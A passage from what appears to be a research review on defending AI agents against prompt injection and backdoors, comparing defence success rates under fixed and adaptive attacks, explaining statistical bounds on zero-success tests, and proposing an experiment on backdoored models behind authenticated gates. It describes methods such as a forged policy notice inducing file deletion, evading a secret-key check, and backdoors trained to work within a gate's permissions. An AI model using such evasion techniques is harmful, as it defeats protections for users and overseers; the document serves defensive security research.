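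In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built a cheaper attack that anyone with access to a strong model could run. The model rewrites the injected text over six rounds, and its only feedback is how often each version worked. The table compares fixed and adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and MetaSecAlign, and Ma and colleagues tested the other three defenses on a GPT-4o-mini agent.

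| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspected injections | 0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Has a model clean the data | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits tool calls, with a model as judge | 2.6% | 6.4% |

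PIGuard did much worse in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, where 71% of attacks succeeded. Their attacker could also see the filter's confidence score, which probably explains part of the difference. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap on a small Qwen model, where defences that let through few fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones.

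Filters appear strong against fixed attacks because they have learned to recognize such attacks, but an adaptive attacker only has to find a text that looks different. One successful attack used a fake notice of a new company policy that required staff to log calendar changes by deleting a tracking file. The notice looked like ordinary office procedure, so a filter that blocked it would also block many genuine notices.

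Vague orders make filtering even harder. Against PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the action and its details, and 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. In the second case, the attacker can add an entry to the document.

Another reason fixed attacks make secret tags look safer than they are is that they mostly test whether an outsider can guess the secret. Nasr and colleagues didn't test FATH, but they did test Data Sentinel, which asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text. If the model returns the key, Data Sentinel treats the text as safe. The successful attacks redefined the task so mildly that the text passed the check and the agent still did the attacker's task, so they never had to discover the key. Attacks on FATH similarly get the wrong text inside the correct tag.

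Defences that limit what the agent can do held up better. Ma and colleagues' attacks succeeded no more than 11% of the time on any type of task against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, which all restrict tool calls. The success rate against DRIFT still more than doubled under adaptive attack, perhaps because DRIFT relies partly on a model's judgement. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced the agent's usefulness the most on four of the five models.

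Models have become much harder to fool since these defences appeared. Attacks that people devised in a public competition now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. But *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a November report from Google DeepMind, shows that stronger attackers still get through. The attackers were 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and successful ideas and could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. Of the seven models tested, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66% of the scenarios, and the other six resisted in 10% or fewer.

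The attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure when the user had asked to book a tutor. Harmless goals test whether a model follows injected instructions without also testing whether it recognises a crime. A model might refuse more often if the goal were theft. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off Google's protections outside the Gemini models, so the results don't show how often attacks on Google's products would succeed.

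### How to read a zero

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If there are no successes in 85 trials (the size of NCS's wrong-argument test), the upper bound on the success rate is about 3.5%. With no successes in 30 trials, the bound is about 9.5%.

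These bounds are too low when the trials resemble each other. Lamerton and Roger found that audits from outside the model missed narrow secret loyalties unless the auditors knew the beneficiary. Each zero they report is based on 30 answers to ten prompts, with each prompt used three times. If the answers to a repeated prompt always agreed, there would effectively be ten trials, and the upper bound would be 26%.

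More generally, if each prompt is used m times and the correlation between its results is ρ, then n trials are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Leong ran 50 prompts ten times each on many models, and found correlations from 0 for GPT-5-nano to 0.97 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. At 0.97, the 500 trials are worth about 51. A set of results that are all zero can't reveal its own correlation, because nothing in it varies. AgentDojo's cases are also related, since the benchmark combines the same attacker goals with many user tasks.

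Sometimes an attack never succeeds because the test didn't work. In one of Leong's experiments, all the original GPT-5.5 trials had ended in a software error but were recorded as successful resistance. In another test, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview never deleted the files when an attacker asked, but it didn't delete them for an authorised user with the same message format either. *RAISED* (2026) describes an automated attack that never succeeded and so had no feedback to learn from, and it doesn't count this result as evidence of robustness.

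Measured attack rates also depend on the scoring rule. Leong gave agents a forged notice of authority and checked whether they tried to delete a protected folder. The average rate was 1.21% when only calls naming the folder counted, and 12.9% when calls naming a parent folder also counted. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, *NOMOS* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 10.5% for a Llama model behind a gate, although no malicious tool call had run. The benchmark also missed real harm, including payments that the attacker had diverted to other known payees.

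Even a perfectly run test covers only the kind of attacker it used. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker and a limit of 150 attempts per scenario, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 3% on the attack success rate. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker instead, it succeeded in 13 scenarios.

### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have put a deliberately backdoored model behind an authenticated gate. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a monitor that inspects tool calls before they run to defend against the date-triggered credential theft described earlier. A small classifier screens each call, and a language model reviews the most suspicious ones in the context of the conversation. The monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones.

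This monitor checks whether a call looks dangerous or unwarranted, while an authenticated gate checks whether someone with authority has approved it. All the malicious calls also used the same command, so the perfect score shows only that the monitor can detect that command in different conversations. The calls came from the conversations used to train the backdoored models, so the test didn't show what a running agent would do after the monitor blocked a call.

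*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns against treating experiments on separate components as evidence about the whole system. Experiments showing that backdoors work and that gates block unauthorised calls therefore don't establish that a gate would contain a backdoor. The paper also points out that testing a model in a chat window can't certify its behaviour inside an agent with different tools and permissions.

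The missing test would compare a clean model with a backdoored one, each with the gate on and off. The clean model should have had the same training without the poisoned examples, as in the control used by Pallakonda and colleagues. All four combinations would process the same signed orders and invoices, with and without the trigger. The researchers would count three outcomes separately:

- **Unauthorised actions**, such as a transfer to a stranger.
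- **Permitted but harmful actions**, such as overpaying a supplier within the agreed limit.
- **Wrongly refused orders**, meaning genuine orders that the gate blocks.

With the gate on, the rate of unauthorised actions should be close to zero for both models, and a higher rate would point to a fault in the gate. To put the upper bound on that rate below 1%, the researchers would need 299 independent trials without an unauthorised action. The more interesting result would be how many more harmful but permitted actions the backdoored model takes than the clean one. This comparison is needed because even the clean model will sometimes overpay by mistake.

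A low count could also mean that the trigger didn't work. In the experiments for *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, the backdoored agents produced a set phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", before acting. A similar signal would let researchers tell a failed trigger from a harmful action that the gate blocked.

The backdoor should be adaptive too, because a tamperer who knows the gate's rules would train the model to do as much damage as possible within its permissions. The researchers should therefore test a backdoor trained with knowledge of the gate, and put some of its triggers in validly signed orders, as a bad-faith signer would.
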